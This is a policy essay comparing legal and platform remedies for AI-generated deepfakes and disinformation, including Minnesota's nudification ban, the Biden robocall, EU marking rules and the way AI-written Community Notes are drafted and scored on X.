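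India has gone furthest in requiring fast removal. Since 20 February 2026, its rules have given platforms three hours, instead of 36, to remove unlawful content after a court or government order. For complaints about intimate images or impersonation, the limit is two hours instead of 24. Platforms that let people make or share synthetic media must label it, and the largest must also ask users to declare it and check those declarations. A platform that fails in these duties can lose its legal protection for what users post. A three-hour limit would have cut the Connolly video's time on Facebook by about three quarters if an order had come as soon as the video appeared. But three hours is too little time for a platform to question an order that a government has issued to protect itself.

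### Liability for the tool

Minnesota has placed the duty one step earlier, on the company whose software makes the fake. Its "nudification" law, in force from 1 August 2026, bars companies from letting users turn a photo of an identifiable person into a realistic image showing an intimate body part that the original did not show. The state can seek up to $500,000 for each violation, and victims can sue. Legislators passed the law by 197 votes to 1 (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban*, 2026). The office cites an estimate that Grok produced about three million sexualised images, including 23,000 that appeared to show children, in the 11 days after an image-editing feature launched on X.

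A correction does little about the harm of a fake nude image, which humiliates the person in it even if every viewer knows it is fake. xAI, which makes Grok, does not dispute Minnesota's interest in stopping people from sharing such images without consent, but it objects to the breadth of the state's law, as Washington Examiner's *Musk's xAI sues Minnesota over nation's first AI 'nudification' law* reports. The company says the law covers pictures of shirtless men, applies even if the person shown agreed, and would cost a company $50 billion if users made 100,000 prohibited images.

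On MPR News' *Minnesota Now with Nina Moini* (2026), the legal scholar Jeff Kosseff identified a deeper problem, strict liability, which makes the company liable whether or not it knew about the image or tried to prevent it. Strict liability gives the company a strong reason to build safeguards, but a company that cannot make them perfect may switch off lawful image editing too. A rule that punished only companies that failed to take reasonable precautions would reduce this risk, though the state would have to prove in each case that the precautions were inadequate.

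The courts have not yet tested these arguments. In September a federal judge refused to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban, mainly because xAI had waited almost three months to sue. On 2 October the Eighth Circuit paused enforcement while xAI appeals, in a one-sentence order that gave no reasons (Bot Mutiny, *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals*, 2026). The US Justice Department has sided with xAI (Constantin, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*, 2026). The appeal was still under review in November. Kosseff suggested that it may settle what an AI company must have known before a state can hold it liable (*Musk's Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI's First Amendment*, 2026).

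### The robocall that imitated Biden

On 21 January 2024, thousands of New Hampshire voters received a call in what sounded like Joe Biden's voice, urging them not to vote in the state's presidential primary two days later. The number on their screens belonged to a former chair of the state's Democratic Party. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had paid for the calls. The New Orleans magician who made the audio told NBC News that the work took less than 20 minutes and cost one dollar.

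This should be an easy case for liability. Investigators identified Kramer within weeks, he lived in the United States, and the call was clearly not satire. In August 2024 Lingo Telecom, which had transmitted the calls, agreed to pay $1 million and to check callers' identities more strictly. In September the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates US telephone networks, fined Kramer $6 million. The fine was for disguising the caller's number, which would have been just as illegal if a human had done the impersonation.

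New Hampshire charged Kramer with voter suppression and impersonating a candidate, but a jury acquitted Kramer on every count in June 2025. The defence had argued that the primary was not a real election, because the national party had not sanctioned it, and that Kramer had meant the calls as a warning about AI. The $6 million fine may also go unpaid, because the commission cannot collect it without relying on the Justice Department to sue.

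None of this could help the voters who received the call, because the first penalty came seven months after the primary. Liability works by deterring others, and one case cannot show how many it deterred. Comparing states with and without deepfake laws would give better evidence, but online fakes cross state lines, and states have rarely enforced these laws. California, for example, never enforced AB 2839 before the court blocked it. If Kramer did want to publicize the dangers of AI, prosecution may even have helped him do so.

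The settlement with Lingo is more encouraging for supporters of liability. Kramer received no criminal penalty and may never pay the civil ones, while Lingo paid and agreed to new checks. A telephone company expects to stay in business, so it has a lasting reason to change its practices, and those changes affect every caller who uses it. The same reasoning supports duties on platforms and toolmakers.

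### Mistakes, jokes and makers out of reach

Liability for hosting content pushes platforms toward removal. Under AB 2655, a candidate could sue a platform for leaving a post up, but, as X Corp. points out, nobody could sue for a wrongful removal. Mendez found that this would lead platforms to censor too much. The TAKE IT DOWN Act has a similar imbalance because it protects platforms that remove a lawful image in good faith.

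Platforms would also have to make a very large number of these decisions. X Corp. received about 224 million user reports of all kinds in the first half of 2024, more than 1.2 million a day. AB 2655 would have covered at least 866 candidates in the 2026 elections, and a legislative committee warned that a platform would need to know who was running, when, and whether each had really said the words attributed to them. X has an obvious interest in making the task look impossible, but this warning came from a committee of the legislature that was considering the bill.

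Evidence from other removal systems suggests that the worry is justified. The closest parallel is copyright, where US law has long given platforms a reason to remove material on request. Urban, Karaganis and Schofield examined a large sample of these requests in *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (2016) and judged nearly 30% to be of questionable validity. A 2024 study by The Future of Free Speech found that at least 87.5% of the deleted comments it examined on Facebook and YouTube in France, Germany and Sweden were legal. However, platforms also delete legal comments under their own rules, such as those against spam, and the study does not establish which deletions the law caused.

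Supporters of removal can partly address wrongful takedowns by requiring platforms to give reasons and hear appeals, as the Digital Services Act does, or by penalising people who file false reports. But these safeguards take time, and a joke about a candidate may matter little if an appeal restores it after the election. Removal that is fast enough to protect voters will therefore lead to some mistakes that nobody can repair, just as a correction may reach some voters too late.

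Such mistakes are most likely with satire. AB 2655 exempted satire and parody without defining either. X Corp. asked how a moderator should treat a Republican advertisement that used AI images to depict an imagined second Biden term, or an AI picture of police arresting Donald Trump. At a hearing on AB 2839, which defined deceptive media in almost the same way, California's lawyers would not say whether the law covered Kohls's parody of Harris. In Minnesota, by contrast, a judge found that Kohls could not challenge the state's election law because the video's parody label meant it would not deceive anyone, according to MediaPost's *Political Commentator, Lawmaker Press Challenge To Minnesota's 'Deep Fake' Ban*. A law limited to false claims about voting or a candidate's withdrawal would apply to far less satire, but it would not cover an invented scandal.

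American courts are unlikely to punish makers abroad, such as whoever produced the Russian video of the Pennsylvania ballots, so a rule that depends on punishing makers would have done nothing about that video. A platform can remove a video without knowing who made it, which is the best argument for giving platforms the duty to remove such videos. Liability for toolmakers would cover fewer cases because, as the California Attorney General's Office notes, anyone can download free AI models. A person who runs one at home can remove its safeguards, and the company that released it may never learn what that person made.

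## The case for matching the remedy to the harm

Defenders of counterspeech usually cite jokes and political insults, while defenders of removal cite false polling notices and sexual images. Each side may be right about its own examples. The third position is that counterspeech can replace removal for some synthetic falsehoods but not others, so the remedy should depend on how each fake causes harm.

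In *Falsehoods and the First Amendment*, Harvard law professor Cass Sunstein (2020) proposed a general rule that would protect a false statement unless the government could show that it will cause serious harm and that no approach more protective of speech would avoid that harm. Justice Breyer had favored a similar test in *Alvarez*, one that weighs a law's harm to speech without almost automatically upholding or rejecting the law. Park (2024), in *A Marketplace (Failure) of Ideas*, also argues for a proportionality approach, because existing First Amendment categories are poorly suited to foreign disinformation made with AI.

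In *When Are Lies Constitutionally Protected?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2022), First Amendment scholar Eugene Volokh asks who is best placed to establish the truth. When a candidate lies, the opponent has the motive and the means to answer, and journalists pay attention, while prosecutors, judges and jurors may take sides. When someone lies about a private person, few others care enough to reply, so a libel court may be the only place where anyone works out what happened.

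Volokh treats lies about when, where and how to vote, and about who may vote, as a special case. A law can define them narrowly, anyone can check them against the official rules, and they often come too late for officials or the press to undo the damage. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California cited this distinction when it suggested a narrower law for California. But Volokh's 2022 argument is tentative. In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), the Supreme Court protected the false claim that police had arrested Martin Luther King seven times, which was also narrow and easy to check. The Supreme Court has since written that states may ban "messages intended to mislead voters about voting requirements and procedures", but that case concerned polling places. An essay in Tablet treats the wider question as unresolved.

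The Connolly bulletin contained lies on both sides of Volokh's line. Its claim that the election would not take place was about voting procedure, while its claim that Connolly had withdrawn was about a candidate, though just as easy to check. Volokh also considers a law limited to the last three days of a campaign, which would just have covered the bulletin. But for most campaign lies, Volokh prefers to let candidates answer each other, calling this "the least bad of a bad set of options".

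### Four tests

Four questions help to sort fakes by remedy:

1. Does the harm depend on people believing the fake? A correction works by changing beliefs, so it cannot repair an injury that remains when nobody is fooled.
2. Is there time to answer? The deadline is the moment when people act on the fake, such as polling day.
3. Can the truth be shown? A doubtful viewer needs evidence, such as an official timetable or a full recording, not just a denial.
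4. Can the damage be undone? A voter who wrongly thinks less of a candidate in June can think again by November, but nobody can return a lost vote.

Counterspeech can replace removal only if the harm depends on people believing the content and someone can show the truth. There must also be time to respond before the harm occurs, unless the damage can be undone, in which case a late correction still helps.

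AI can affect whether a correction comes in time and whether there is proof to support it. A language model can draft a correction in seconds and may help find the original of a doctored clip. It cannot change whether the harm depends on people believing the fake or whether the damage is reversible. Better AI should therefore let counterspeech handle more fakes, but not all of them, however good the corrections become.

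Failing these tests does not make a fake easy to remove, as the platforms' record in Ireland shows.

### Six cases

| Fake | Does harm depend on belief? | Time to answer? | Can the truth be shown? | Can damage be undone? | Remedy that fits best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voting instruction in a cloned voice | Yes | Rarely | Yes | No, once polls close | Removal and liability, plus an official correction |
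| Sexual deepfake | Only partly | No | Often, but it helps little | No | Removal and liability |
| Parody of a candidate | Yes | Usually | Usually | Mostly | Leave up, with a note if it fools people |
| Atrocity footage during a riot or war | Yes | Rarely | Often not quickly | No | Slow its spread, then decide |
| Fraudulent advert with a cloned celebrity | Yes | Rarely | Yes | Sometimes | Removal and liability |
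| Fabricated quotation in a slow policy debate | Yes | Yes | Usually | Mostly | Correction |

In the voting case, a correction is useful but should not be the only remedy. A platform can remove the recording while election officials broadcast the correct date. Where there is no post to act on, as with the robocall imitating Biden, the only remedies left are penalties and a public warning.

Fraudulent advertisements are easier to remove than most political fakes because the platform sells the space and can check the advertiser before the advertisement runs. Removing them also suppresses little speech that anyone would defend. Enforcement is the harder part, and Romero-Moreno argues in *The enforced technical mandate* that financial deepfake fraud has outpaced existing regulation. Victims may recover some payments, but a note that appears after they have paid does not help them do so.

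Parody can fool people. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California found that ordinary people had mistaken the plaintiffs' satirical videos for real ones, and California had argued that a voter could have believed the Harris parody. But Harris's campaign had more than three months to answer that video before the election, and voters could compare it with her many public statements.

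Someone might fabricate a quotation from a speech in which a minister promises to cut pensions, a year before parliament votes on a reform. The minister can point to the transcript, and people who were misled can learn the truth well before the vote. If the fake were presented as a record of a private conversation instead, the minister might need a libel suit.

### The two hardest cases

A sexual deepfake can harm the person it depicts even if nobody believes it is real. Sunstein wrote that without such belief "there should be no harm", which is right for the example he gave, a 1960s rock group playing modern songs, but not for this case. If a pupil makes a fake nude picture of a classmate, others who know that she never posed for it have still seen it and may think of it when they meet her, and she knows this. A correction can stop people from thinking that she posed, which matters if her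 parents or teachers see the image, but it leaves most of the injury in place. An experiment that measured only whether viewers believed the picture was real would miss this injury.

Sunstein's own account of how people process deepfakes supports the same conclusion. Drawing on psychology, Sunstein suggests that a fake can still influence fast, automatic thinking after slow, deliberate thinking has learned the truth, like "a kind of mental echo". Yet under Sunstein's proposed legal test, the government may act only if a deepfake is neither obvious nor prominently disclosed, and would cause serious embarrassment or reputational harm. The test would not cover a fake nude with "AI-generated" printed across the top.

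With non-consensual intimate deepfakes, the image itself is the harm. Removal reduces the number of people who will see it, though it cannot make others forget it. The TAKE IT DOWN Act's removal duty therefore fits this harm better than any label could. Platforms also don't have to rule on a political question, only on whether the person shown consented. Some cases remain difficult, such as a satirist's picture of a naked president, and a law needs to distinguish crude caricature from realistic images.

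Atrocity footage is hard to counter for a different reason. People may act on it before anyone can verify it. Suppose that during a riot someone posts a video in which men from one community burn down a shop with people inside. The video does harm only if people believe it, but a crowd may act within the hour, and a later correction can't undo any deaths. There is no transcript or timetable to check the video against, so investigators have to identify the street, compare the weather with records and trace the earliest copy, and they may be unable to reach the place.

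These answers seem to favor removal, but if the footage is real, removing it hides evidence of a crime, and the people who committed the crime have the strongest reason to call it fake. Governments have also abused the power to punish false reports in wartime. Volokh describes *Schaefer v. United States* (1920), in which the Supreme Court upheld a conviction at a German-language newspaper partly because the paper had changed a senator's warning of "bread lines" to "bread riots". Justice Brandeis dissented, seven years before he wrote the opinion in *Whitney* that made counterspeech famous.

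The best remedy here is one that a platform can reverse. The platform can slow the video's spread, warn viewers that nobody has verified it, and keep a copy for investigators. Suppose that seven in ten such videos are fake. Permanently removing all of them would hide real evidence three times in ten. Limiting sharing for six hours would affect the same real videos, but would delay them by only six hours. That delay is still harmful if the footage would have warned people to leave the area.

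### Between leaving up and taking down

In *Content Moderation Remedies*, Goldman (2021) describes dozens of remedies that internet services have used and argues against treating moderation as a choice between removing a post and doing nothing. Four of these remedies matter most for synthetic disinformation.

A warning label may cover a video until the viewer clicks through it, or appear below the video, where the viewer may notice it only after watching. Demotion, or downranking, shrinks a post's audience without explanation. Limits on sharing make a post harder to pass on, for example by disabling the repost button. WhatsApp caps the number of chats to which a user can forward a message at once. A provenance mark records how a file was made, either in data attached to the file or in a watermark, a hidden pattern in the image or sound that software can detect.

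Demotion and sharing limits give people time to respond, and provenance marks can help show what is true. None of these measures is enough for a sexual deepfake, because a demoted image still humiliates the person in it, even if fewer people see it.

Facebook's policy of January 2020 sorted fakes partly by technique, which is a poor indicator of how much harm a video does. As Sunstein explains, Facebook said it would remove AI-made videos that would mislead an average person into thinking someone had said something they never said. It would leave up other videos that fact-checkers had found false, but add a warning and greatly reduce their distribution. Sunstein objected that the removal rule covered words but not deeds, so it would not have applied to an AI-made video of a candidate beating a child. The rule also left out simpler editing, such as the slowed-down video that made Nancy Pelosi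 appear drunk.

In the United States, mandatory labels also raise First Amendment problems. Stewart and Littau (2026), in *The Right to Lie with AI?*, review laws in 20 states and find strong constitutional protection for false political speech. In First Amendment Watch's *Does the First Amendment Protect Political Deepfakes?*, Stewart and another scholar call mandatory labeling the most effective approach the Constitution would allow. The California case gives only weak support for that view. In 2024 Judge Mendez wrote that a narrow enough labeling rule might survive, and he left one disclosure rule in force, which required a spoken notice at the start and end of an audio recording and every two minutes in between (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California). The 2025 ruling struck down that rule too, because it applied only to candidates who portrayed themselves.

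### Marking duties in the European Union

European law goes much further. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required companies that supply AI systems to put a machine-readable mark in synthetic audio, images, video and text. Those who use the systems must tell the audience when they publish a deepfake, and must label AI-written text on matters of public interest unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

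The Digital Omnibus, an amending law, took effect on 27 July, according to Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. Ropes & Gray's *You Talkin' to Me?* explains that the law gave systems already on the market before August until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output, but did not extend the deadline for deployers' duties. The marking duty has therefore applied to all systems only since December. The same law bans "nudifier" apps from December, which matches the conclusion that labels do not suit sexual deepfakes.

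The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, published in June, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply. About 190 companies and organisations had signed it by the end of July, according to the Commission. Companies that use other methods must show that those methods are adequate.

The EU's definition of a deepfake includes realistic fakes of existing places and events, so it would cover an invented massacre in a real town even if no viewer could recognise anyone in it. The EBU's *European media call on the Commission to refrain from unhelpful labelling obligations* (2026) reports broadcasters' warning that the definition is too broad and would lead to systematic over-labelling of trusted media. Greenberg Traurig's *Deepfakes, Chatbots, AI-Generated Text* explains that a draft of the Commission's guidelines also required a label when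 nobody intended to deceive. Satire gets a lighter rule, under which the disclosure must not spoil the audience's enjoyment of the work.

For a mark to help a voter, the generator has to embed it, the mark has to survive copying, and the platform has to detect it and show a notice. People can get around this by running a free model without marking or by filming a screen. The maker of a malicious fake is unlikely to label it, and the AI Act's deployer duties don't apply to personal, non-professional use. The Digital Services Act lists marking deepfakes as one of several measures the largest platforms may take, though Taylor Wessing's *The EU's High-Stakes Bet on Taming Deepfakes* treats it as a requirement.

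Even a mark that survives shows only that AI made or altered the file. The deepfake of James Talarico would carry one even though Talarico had written the words, while real footage with a false caption would carry none. If viewers came to treat unmarked videos as genuine, they would trust the fakes whose makers had avoided marking. Förster, Deck and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Level Strategy for Deepfake Content Moderation under EU Regulation*, find individual detection and labelling methods insufficient and propose combining several in a score. Verfassungsblog's *The Problems with "General Purpose AI Detectability"* (2026) similarly criticises the code on the grounds that detecting synthetic media is many separate problems, from scams to disinformation.

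### Who does the sorting, and how fast

Free-speech advocates object that someone has to do the sorting, and that officials will use the job to decide what is true. Volokh gives the example of Thomas Cooper, whom a jury convicted under the Sedition Act of 1798 over a leaflet that said President Adams had created a standing army. The judge treated this political description as a factual error, telling the jury it was false because Congress could fund the army for only two years at a time. McIntyre, Yousefi and Sánchez Galera (2026), in *Regulatory Innovations and Policy Options for Synthetic Media and Digital Democracy*, see a similar danger in current European policy, where efforts to detect and limit fakes can make governments, experts or technology companies the arbiters of truth. They would still keep light versions of these measures.

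Political opponents can misuse the sorting too. A Massachusetts court that struck down a law against campaign lies in 2015 warned of bogus complaints filed just before an election. Techdirt's *The First Amendment Gives You The Right To Lie, Even With AI* predicts that campaigns will regularly seek court orders to silence their rivals.

This objection is strong for atrocity footage and parody, but weaker for voting instructions, because the polling date is a matter of fact. Predicting harm is a bigger problem for the third position. *Destined to Deceive*, a note in the *Michigan Law Review*, proposes regulating deepfakes based on foreseeable harm. But Judge Mendez found AB 2839's standard of "reasonably likely to harm" a candidate's prospects too vague, because a fake video of a candidate calling for open borders might please some voters and anger others. A workable law would have to name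 specific harms in advance, such as a false polling date, and would not cover harms that lawmakers did not foresee.

Supporters of removal object that sorting takes too long. Facebook needed almost 12 hours to act on the Connolly bulletin, which was an easy case. A moderator who must answer four questions about each post, which may be in a language they don't speak, will be slower. Choosing remedies in advance for common types of fake would help, since the moderator would only have to recognise the type. But a new post may not fit any type, and whoever makes a fake can add a joke so that it looks like parody.

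A platform could avoid both objections by slowing every post that spreads unusually fast during a riot or in the last days before a vote. Nobody would have to judge first whether a post was true, and the limit could start automatically. But it would also slow accurate warnings and corrections, unless the platform exempted election officials and emergency services.

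## How AI-written corrections get published on X

X admitted its first AI note writer on 2 September 2025, four days after Judge Mendez cited Community Notes as an alternative to California's deepfake law. In the first three weeks of May 2026, eight AI accounts wrote just over half of the notes X published, according to Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception. Indicator considers X the largest live test of automated fact-checking, which makes it the best place to check whether AI can supply answers cheaply enough to keep up with fakes. AI has made drafts plentiful, but X publishes a draft only if human volunteers approve it, and about nine in ten proposed notes are never published.

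### From a flagged post to a submitted note

X users who doubt a post can request a note on it or publicly ask Grok whether it is true, and X treats both as signs that the post may mislead. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes how X sorts these posts into four feeds for AI note writers. The researchers run Community Notes for X, so they know the system from the inside and have an interest in its reputation. The strictest feed takes in about 430 posts a day, each questioned by several users, while the loosest takes in about 24,000 and may include a post after a single question.

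Outsiders can run AI note writers too. A new writer must first produce 50 test notes, and software checks whether the links work and whether the notes are abusive, address the post's claim, and avoid adding opinion. By June 2026, 65 accounts had started this trial and 32 had gone on to submit notes to human raters. X limits each note to 280 characters and requires a link to a source.

X also limits how many notes each AI writer may submit per day, based on the writer's hit rate. This is its published notes minus the notes that raters rejected, divided by all its notes. A hit rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows 500, the maximum. Human contributors average about 1.4% on notes with enough ratings to judge, so an AI writer has to do much better than the average person to submit notes in large numbers.

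The largest writer by far is the Community Writer, which X built and runs through several accounts. A model first predicts whether a post is likely to earn a published note, based on the post's text, its audience and its author's history. Two versions of Grok, one of them specially trained on past notes, then research the posts that pass by searching the web and X itself. Either version can decline to write a note if the post needs no correction or if no good source turns up.

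Other programs reject weak drafts. One estimates whether raters will find the draft helpful, and another compares it with 100 recent successes and 100 recent failures. A third examines screenshots of the post and of the cited sources. If the draft claims that footage is out of context, the source must contain exactly the same footage. That rule works well for an old clip with a new caption. But a fully AI-generated video like the Connolly bulletin has no original to match, so a note on it would need other evidence, such as a statement from RTÉ.

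Drafts that pass go to the human raters, who can see that AI wrote them. The Community Writer checks the ratings on its notes every minute and deletes notes that look likely to fail, sometimes after only three ratings, so that volunteers do not waste time on them.

Miller and colleagues counted how many posts in the loosest feed reached each stage between 2 and 29 June 2026:

| Stage | Posts |
|---|---|
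| In the feed | 682,889 |
| Kept by the prediction model | 116,649 |
| Received a draft note | 76,787 |
| Received a submitted note | 8,981 |
| Received a published note | 946 |

Many posts in the feed were probably accurate, so the drop from 682,889 to 946 is not a failure rate. But the prediction model wrongly discarded about a quarter of the posts in this feed that later carried a published note written by a human. It also drops posts with too few views to attract enough raters, so the system is poorly suited to correcting a fake aimed at a single town.

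X trained the models and filters on what raters had liked before, mostly to get notes that raters would approve, but raters can like a note that is wrong.

### How X scores a note

A rater can mark a note helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, which X counts as 1, 0.5 and 0. Taking the average would let a large group of like-minded users publish whatever it wanted. X instead fits a statistical model to all the ratings and refits it every hour:

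predicted rating = average rating + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The generosity term accounts for raters who mark nearly everything helpful. The viewpoints are numbers that the model estimates from who has agreed with whom in the past. Raters don't declare a party, but in practice negative numbers go with left-leaning raters and positive ones with right-leaning raters. When a rater and a note have viewpoints of the same sign, the product is positive, so the model predicts that the rater will like the note, and their approval adds little to its helpfulness score. That score is the approval left after accounting for generosity and viewpoint.

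Suppose the average rating is 0.3 and two raters of typical generosity have viewpoints of −0.5 (left-leaning) and +0.5 (right-leaning). For a partisan note with a viewpoint of 0.8 and a helpfulness of 0.1, the model predicts a rating of 0.8 from the right-leaning rater (0.3 + 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.5) and 0 from the left-leaning one. For a neutral note with a viewpoint of 0 and a helpfulness of 0.5, it predicts 0.8 from both. X would publish only the neutral note, even though the right-leaning rater's predicted rating is the same for both.

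A note normally needs a helpfulness score of at least 0.40 and a viewpoint score between −0.5 and 0.5 to appear under a post (Laprevotte, 2026, *Needs More Ratings*). It must also meet some smaller conditions, such as a minimum margin of helpful over unhelpful ratings. If raters clearly reject a note, X marks it "Not Helpful". Every other note stays in "Needs More Ratings", where only contributors can see it.

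### How many ratings a note needs

The model deliberately holds down the scores of notes with few ratings. Laprevotte expresses the effect as a formula:

note's score = average residual × k ÷ (k + 8.97)

Here k is the number of ratings. A residual is what remains of one rating after subtracting the average rating, the rater's generosity and the effect of matching viewpoints. The constant of about 8.97 has roughly the same effect as adding nine ratings with residuals of zero, which lowers the score a lot when there are few real ratings but hardly at all when there are hundreds.

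To score 0.40, a note needs k ratings, where k is 3.588 divided by the amount by which its average residual exceeds 0.40. A note with an average residual of 0.6 needs 18 ratings (3.588 ÷ 0.2 = 17.9, rounded up). At 0.8 it needs 9, and at 0.5 it needs 36. A note that averages 0.40 or less cannot qualify, however many people rate it.

This keeps X from publishing a note just because three friends liked it. As a side effect, a helpful rating can lower a note's score enough to keep it from being published. The note with 18 ratings and an average residual of 0.6 scores just over 0.400. Suppose a nineteenth rater marks it helpful, but the model had predicted a rating of 0.7 from this person before considering the note's quality. The residual is only 0.3, and the score falls to 0.397, below the threshold.

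Since November 2025, X has used a second scoring model, which can publish notes with fewer ratings after the main model has scored them. The arithmetic above therefore describes only the main route to publication. Miller and colleagues found that notes generally need at least 10 ratings in practice, and that 54% of the notes still waiting in June had fewer.

### What AI writers have added

In the months after launch, eight AI accounts wrote between 5% and 10% of the notes visible each day, according to an analysis reported by Columbia Journalism Review. By June 2026, the Community Writer alone wrote 41% of proposed notes and 52% of published ones, while using only 22% of all ratings. DiResta (2026) reports in *Briefing* that the six accounts that run it wrote 55% of published notes in September. X therefore writes most of the corrections on its platform, although volunteers still decide which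 ones appear.

The figure for ratings matters most, because X is short of volunteers' time. If every writer needed as few ratings per published note as the Community Writer, the same ratings could produce about 2.4 times as many published notes. That estimate is optimistic, because the posts that the Community Writer skips are probably harder. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, an analysis of X's public data by a free-market think tank, found a similar difference. From September 2025 to March 2026, AI writers used 304 ratings for each published note and human writers used 908.

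Miller and colleagues report that X published 86% more notes a day in September 2026 than just before it admitted AI writers. This before-and-after comparison doesn't isolate the effect of AI writers, because other things changed in the same year. For instance, the second scoring model began publishing notes that would previously have waited.

Not all of the increase is a net gain from AI, either. Suppose X published 100 notes a day before the change and 186 after it. If X's own accounts wrote 55% of the 186, that is about 102 notes, which leaves 84 for everyone else. On these rough figures, other writers now publish fewer notes than before. R Street found that the number of notes people proposed each month held roughly steady up to March 2026, so either human writers cut back later or raters began to give AI notes some of the attention that human notes used to get.

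AI and human writers cover partly different posts. In June, 42% of the posts with a published note had no human-proposed note, and 30% had no AI-proposed note. The 42% probably overstates what AI adds, because a person who sees a good AI note has no reason to write another. The 30% is firmer evidence that X would lose a lot of coverage if people stopped writing notes. Miller and colleagues say human notes do well on topics that move fast or need nuance, and a fake released days before a vote often does both.

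### How raters judge AI notes

The strongest independent evidence comes from *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026). Li and Bakker ran their own AI note writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026. Grok searched for evidence, and an OpenAI model decided whether the post needed a note and wrote it. The writer submitted 1,614 notes. Li and Bakker compared them with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts, using 108,169 ratings from 42,521 people.

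Raters of every political leaning preferred the AI notes to the human ones. Among neutral raters, 90% of ratings on the average AI note were "helpful", against 77% on the average human note. The gain was about 11 points among left-leaning raters (80% against 68%) but only 6 among right-leaning ones (73% against 67%). Raters also praised the AI notes more often for good sources and unbiased language.

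On posts about AI-generated content, however, the AI notes had little or no advantage. Li and Bakker suggest that spotting such content often takes specialised tools, such as reverse image search or a detector for Google's hidden watermarks, which their AI writer did not have. The advantage was largest on health claims and conspiracy theories, where good sources are easy to find, so the average result overstates how well the AI notes do on synthetic disinformation.

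R Street reads the evidence on synthetic media more hopefully. AI writers labelled the post as manipulated media in 39.4% of their notes, compared with 13.3% for human writers, and R Street takes this as a likely sign that AI is better at detecting altered images and video. But the labels show only what AI writers write about. Li and Bakker's ratings are better evidence of the notes' quality, at least as other users judge it.

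Despite the better ratings, X published only 13.07% of Li and Bakker's AI notes, compared with 18.02% of the human ones. The main reason seems to be timing. People can write a note as soon as they see a post, but the AI writer had to wait until enough users had flagged it. On posts with both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came first. Earlier notes are visible for longer, and the median human note had 51 ratings, compared with 22 for the median AI note.

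This gap matters because the scoring formula sets a higher threshold for notes with fewer ratings. A note with 51 ratings needs an average residual of 0.47 to be published, while a note with 22 needs 0.56. X would therefore publish a note averaging 0.5 if it had 51 ratings, but not if it had 22.

Li and Bakker tested this explanation in several ways. Among notes with at least 30 ratings, X published 27.9% of the AI notes and 27.0% of the human ones. For AI and human notes written within an hour of each other on the same post, the rates were 21.6% and 22.8%. Neither difference was statistically significant. When they recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher (0.21 against 0.18). But when they compared pairs of notes and gave every post equal weight, the AI note had the higher score only 46.4% of the time. The results suggest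 that AI notes are about as publishable as human notes on the same posts, a weaker claim than the ratings alone would support.

R Street's figures look much better for AI, with X publishing 18.0% of AI notes and 8.9% of human notes. The difference is probably due to which posts people write about. R Street counted every human note, including those on obscure posts that few people rate, while AI writers work only from posts that users have questioned. In Li and Bakker's sample, where people and AI both wrote about questioned posts, human notes were published at twice R Street's average rate for human notes. DiResta found that X published about 9% of the notes from X's own accounts, counting deleted notes. That rate is similar to those of other leading AI writers and lower than those of some of the most prolific human writers.

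AI writers also tend to correct posts that need no correction. In Li and Bakker's study, raters who criticised an AI note said it was unnecessary 36.6% of the time, compared with 25.7% for human notes. The AI writer sometimes took jokes and opinions literally. R Street describes a note that correctly identified a meme character's origin under a post that was only joking about it. Human raters stop most of these notes before the public sees them, which protects satire better than an automatic label would. R Street estimates that this rating took volunteers about 6,900 hours over seven months.

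### When people help to edit the note

X has also tried involving people earlier in the process. Since February 2026, Grok has drafted "collaborative notes", which it revises after contributors rate them and suggest changes. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 19,146 versions written by early May, on 10,600 posts.

Feedback improved the notes. Final versions scored higher than first drafts, and notes that went through more revisions improved more. Grok adopted 38% of suggestions that criticised a source but only 1% of those that expressed a value judgement. Some contributors used the suggestion box to object to AI writing notes at all, and Grok mostly ignored these objections.

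X published 1.8% of collaborative notes, compared with 14.1% of notes written by AI alone and 9.0% of those written by people alone. Each revision counts as a new note, which may make the collaborative rate look lower than it is. But even if every published version had been on a different post, only about 3% of the posts would have received a published note.

The most likely cause is a lack of raters. The median collaborative note had 5 raters, compared with 12 for AI notes and 23 for human notes. Only 41% of the people who rated a first version came back to rate the second, so a better draft had to win approval almost from scratch. The posts may also have been harder to write notes for, since three quarters had no other note. De and colleagues suggest carrying ratings over from one version to the next, so that a revised note keeps some of its earlier support.

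### Too few ratings, or too little agreement?

Laprevotte puts X's publication rate at 9% of proposed notes and Meta's at 6%. Outsiders can check the figure for X because X releases its notes and ratings. Meta's rate comes from the company, which releases only published notes, and those for just 24 hours. Mantzarlis (2026) reports in *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren’t always fact checks* that Meta publishes about 240 notes a day across its three apps in the United States. In the data Laprevotte used, X published about 310 a day worldwide. Mantzarlis also found that many of Meta's notes gave opinions or unnecessary context instead of checking a fact, so Meta's published total overstates how many corrections readers get.

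More raters would help some of the waiting notes. Laprevotte examined 529,847 notes on X that met every condition of the main model except the score of 0.40. About a third had a high enough average residual and needed only more ratings. These notes seldom got enough ratings later, and 44% of those at least six months old had received no further ratings from established raters after their first day.

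R Street's data show a similar pattern for AI notes. About 22,500 were waiting for a verdict, and R Street classed 7,040 of them as short of ratings. It attributes the rest to a filter that holds back notes supported mainly by one political side. It projects that X would publish about 6,200 of the 7,040 if enough people rated them, because raters had approved 88.8% of the AI notes that reached a verdict. This projection is probably too high because, as Miller and colleagues observe, contributors can skip notes they do not find helpful, so a note without ratings may be one that people looked at and did not like.

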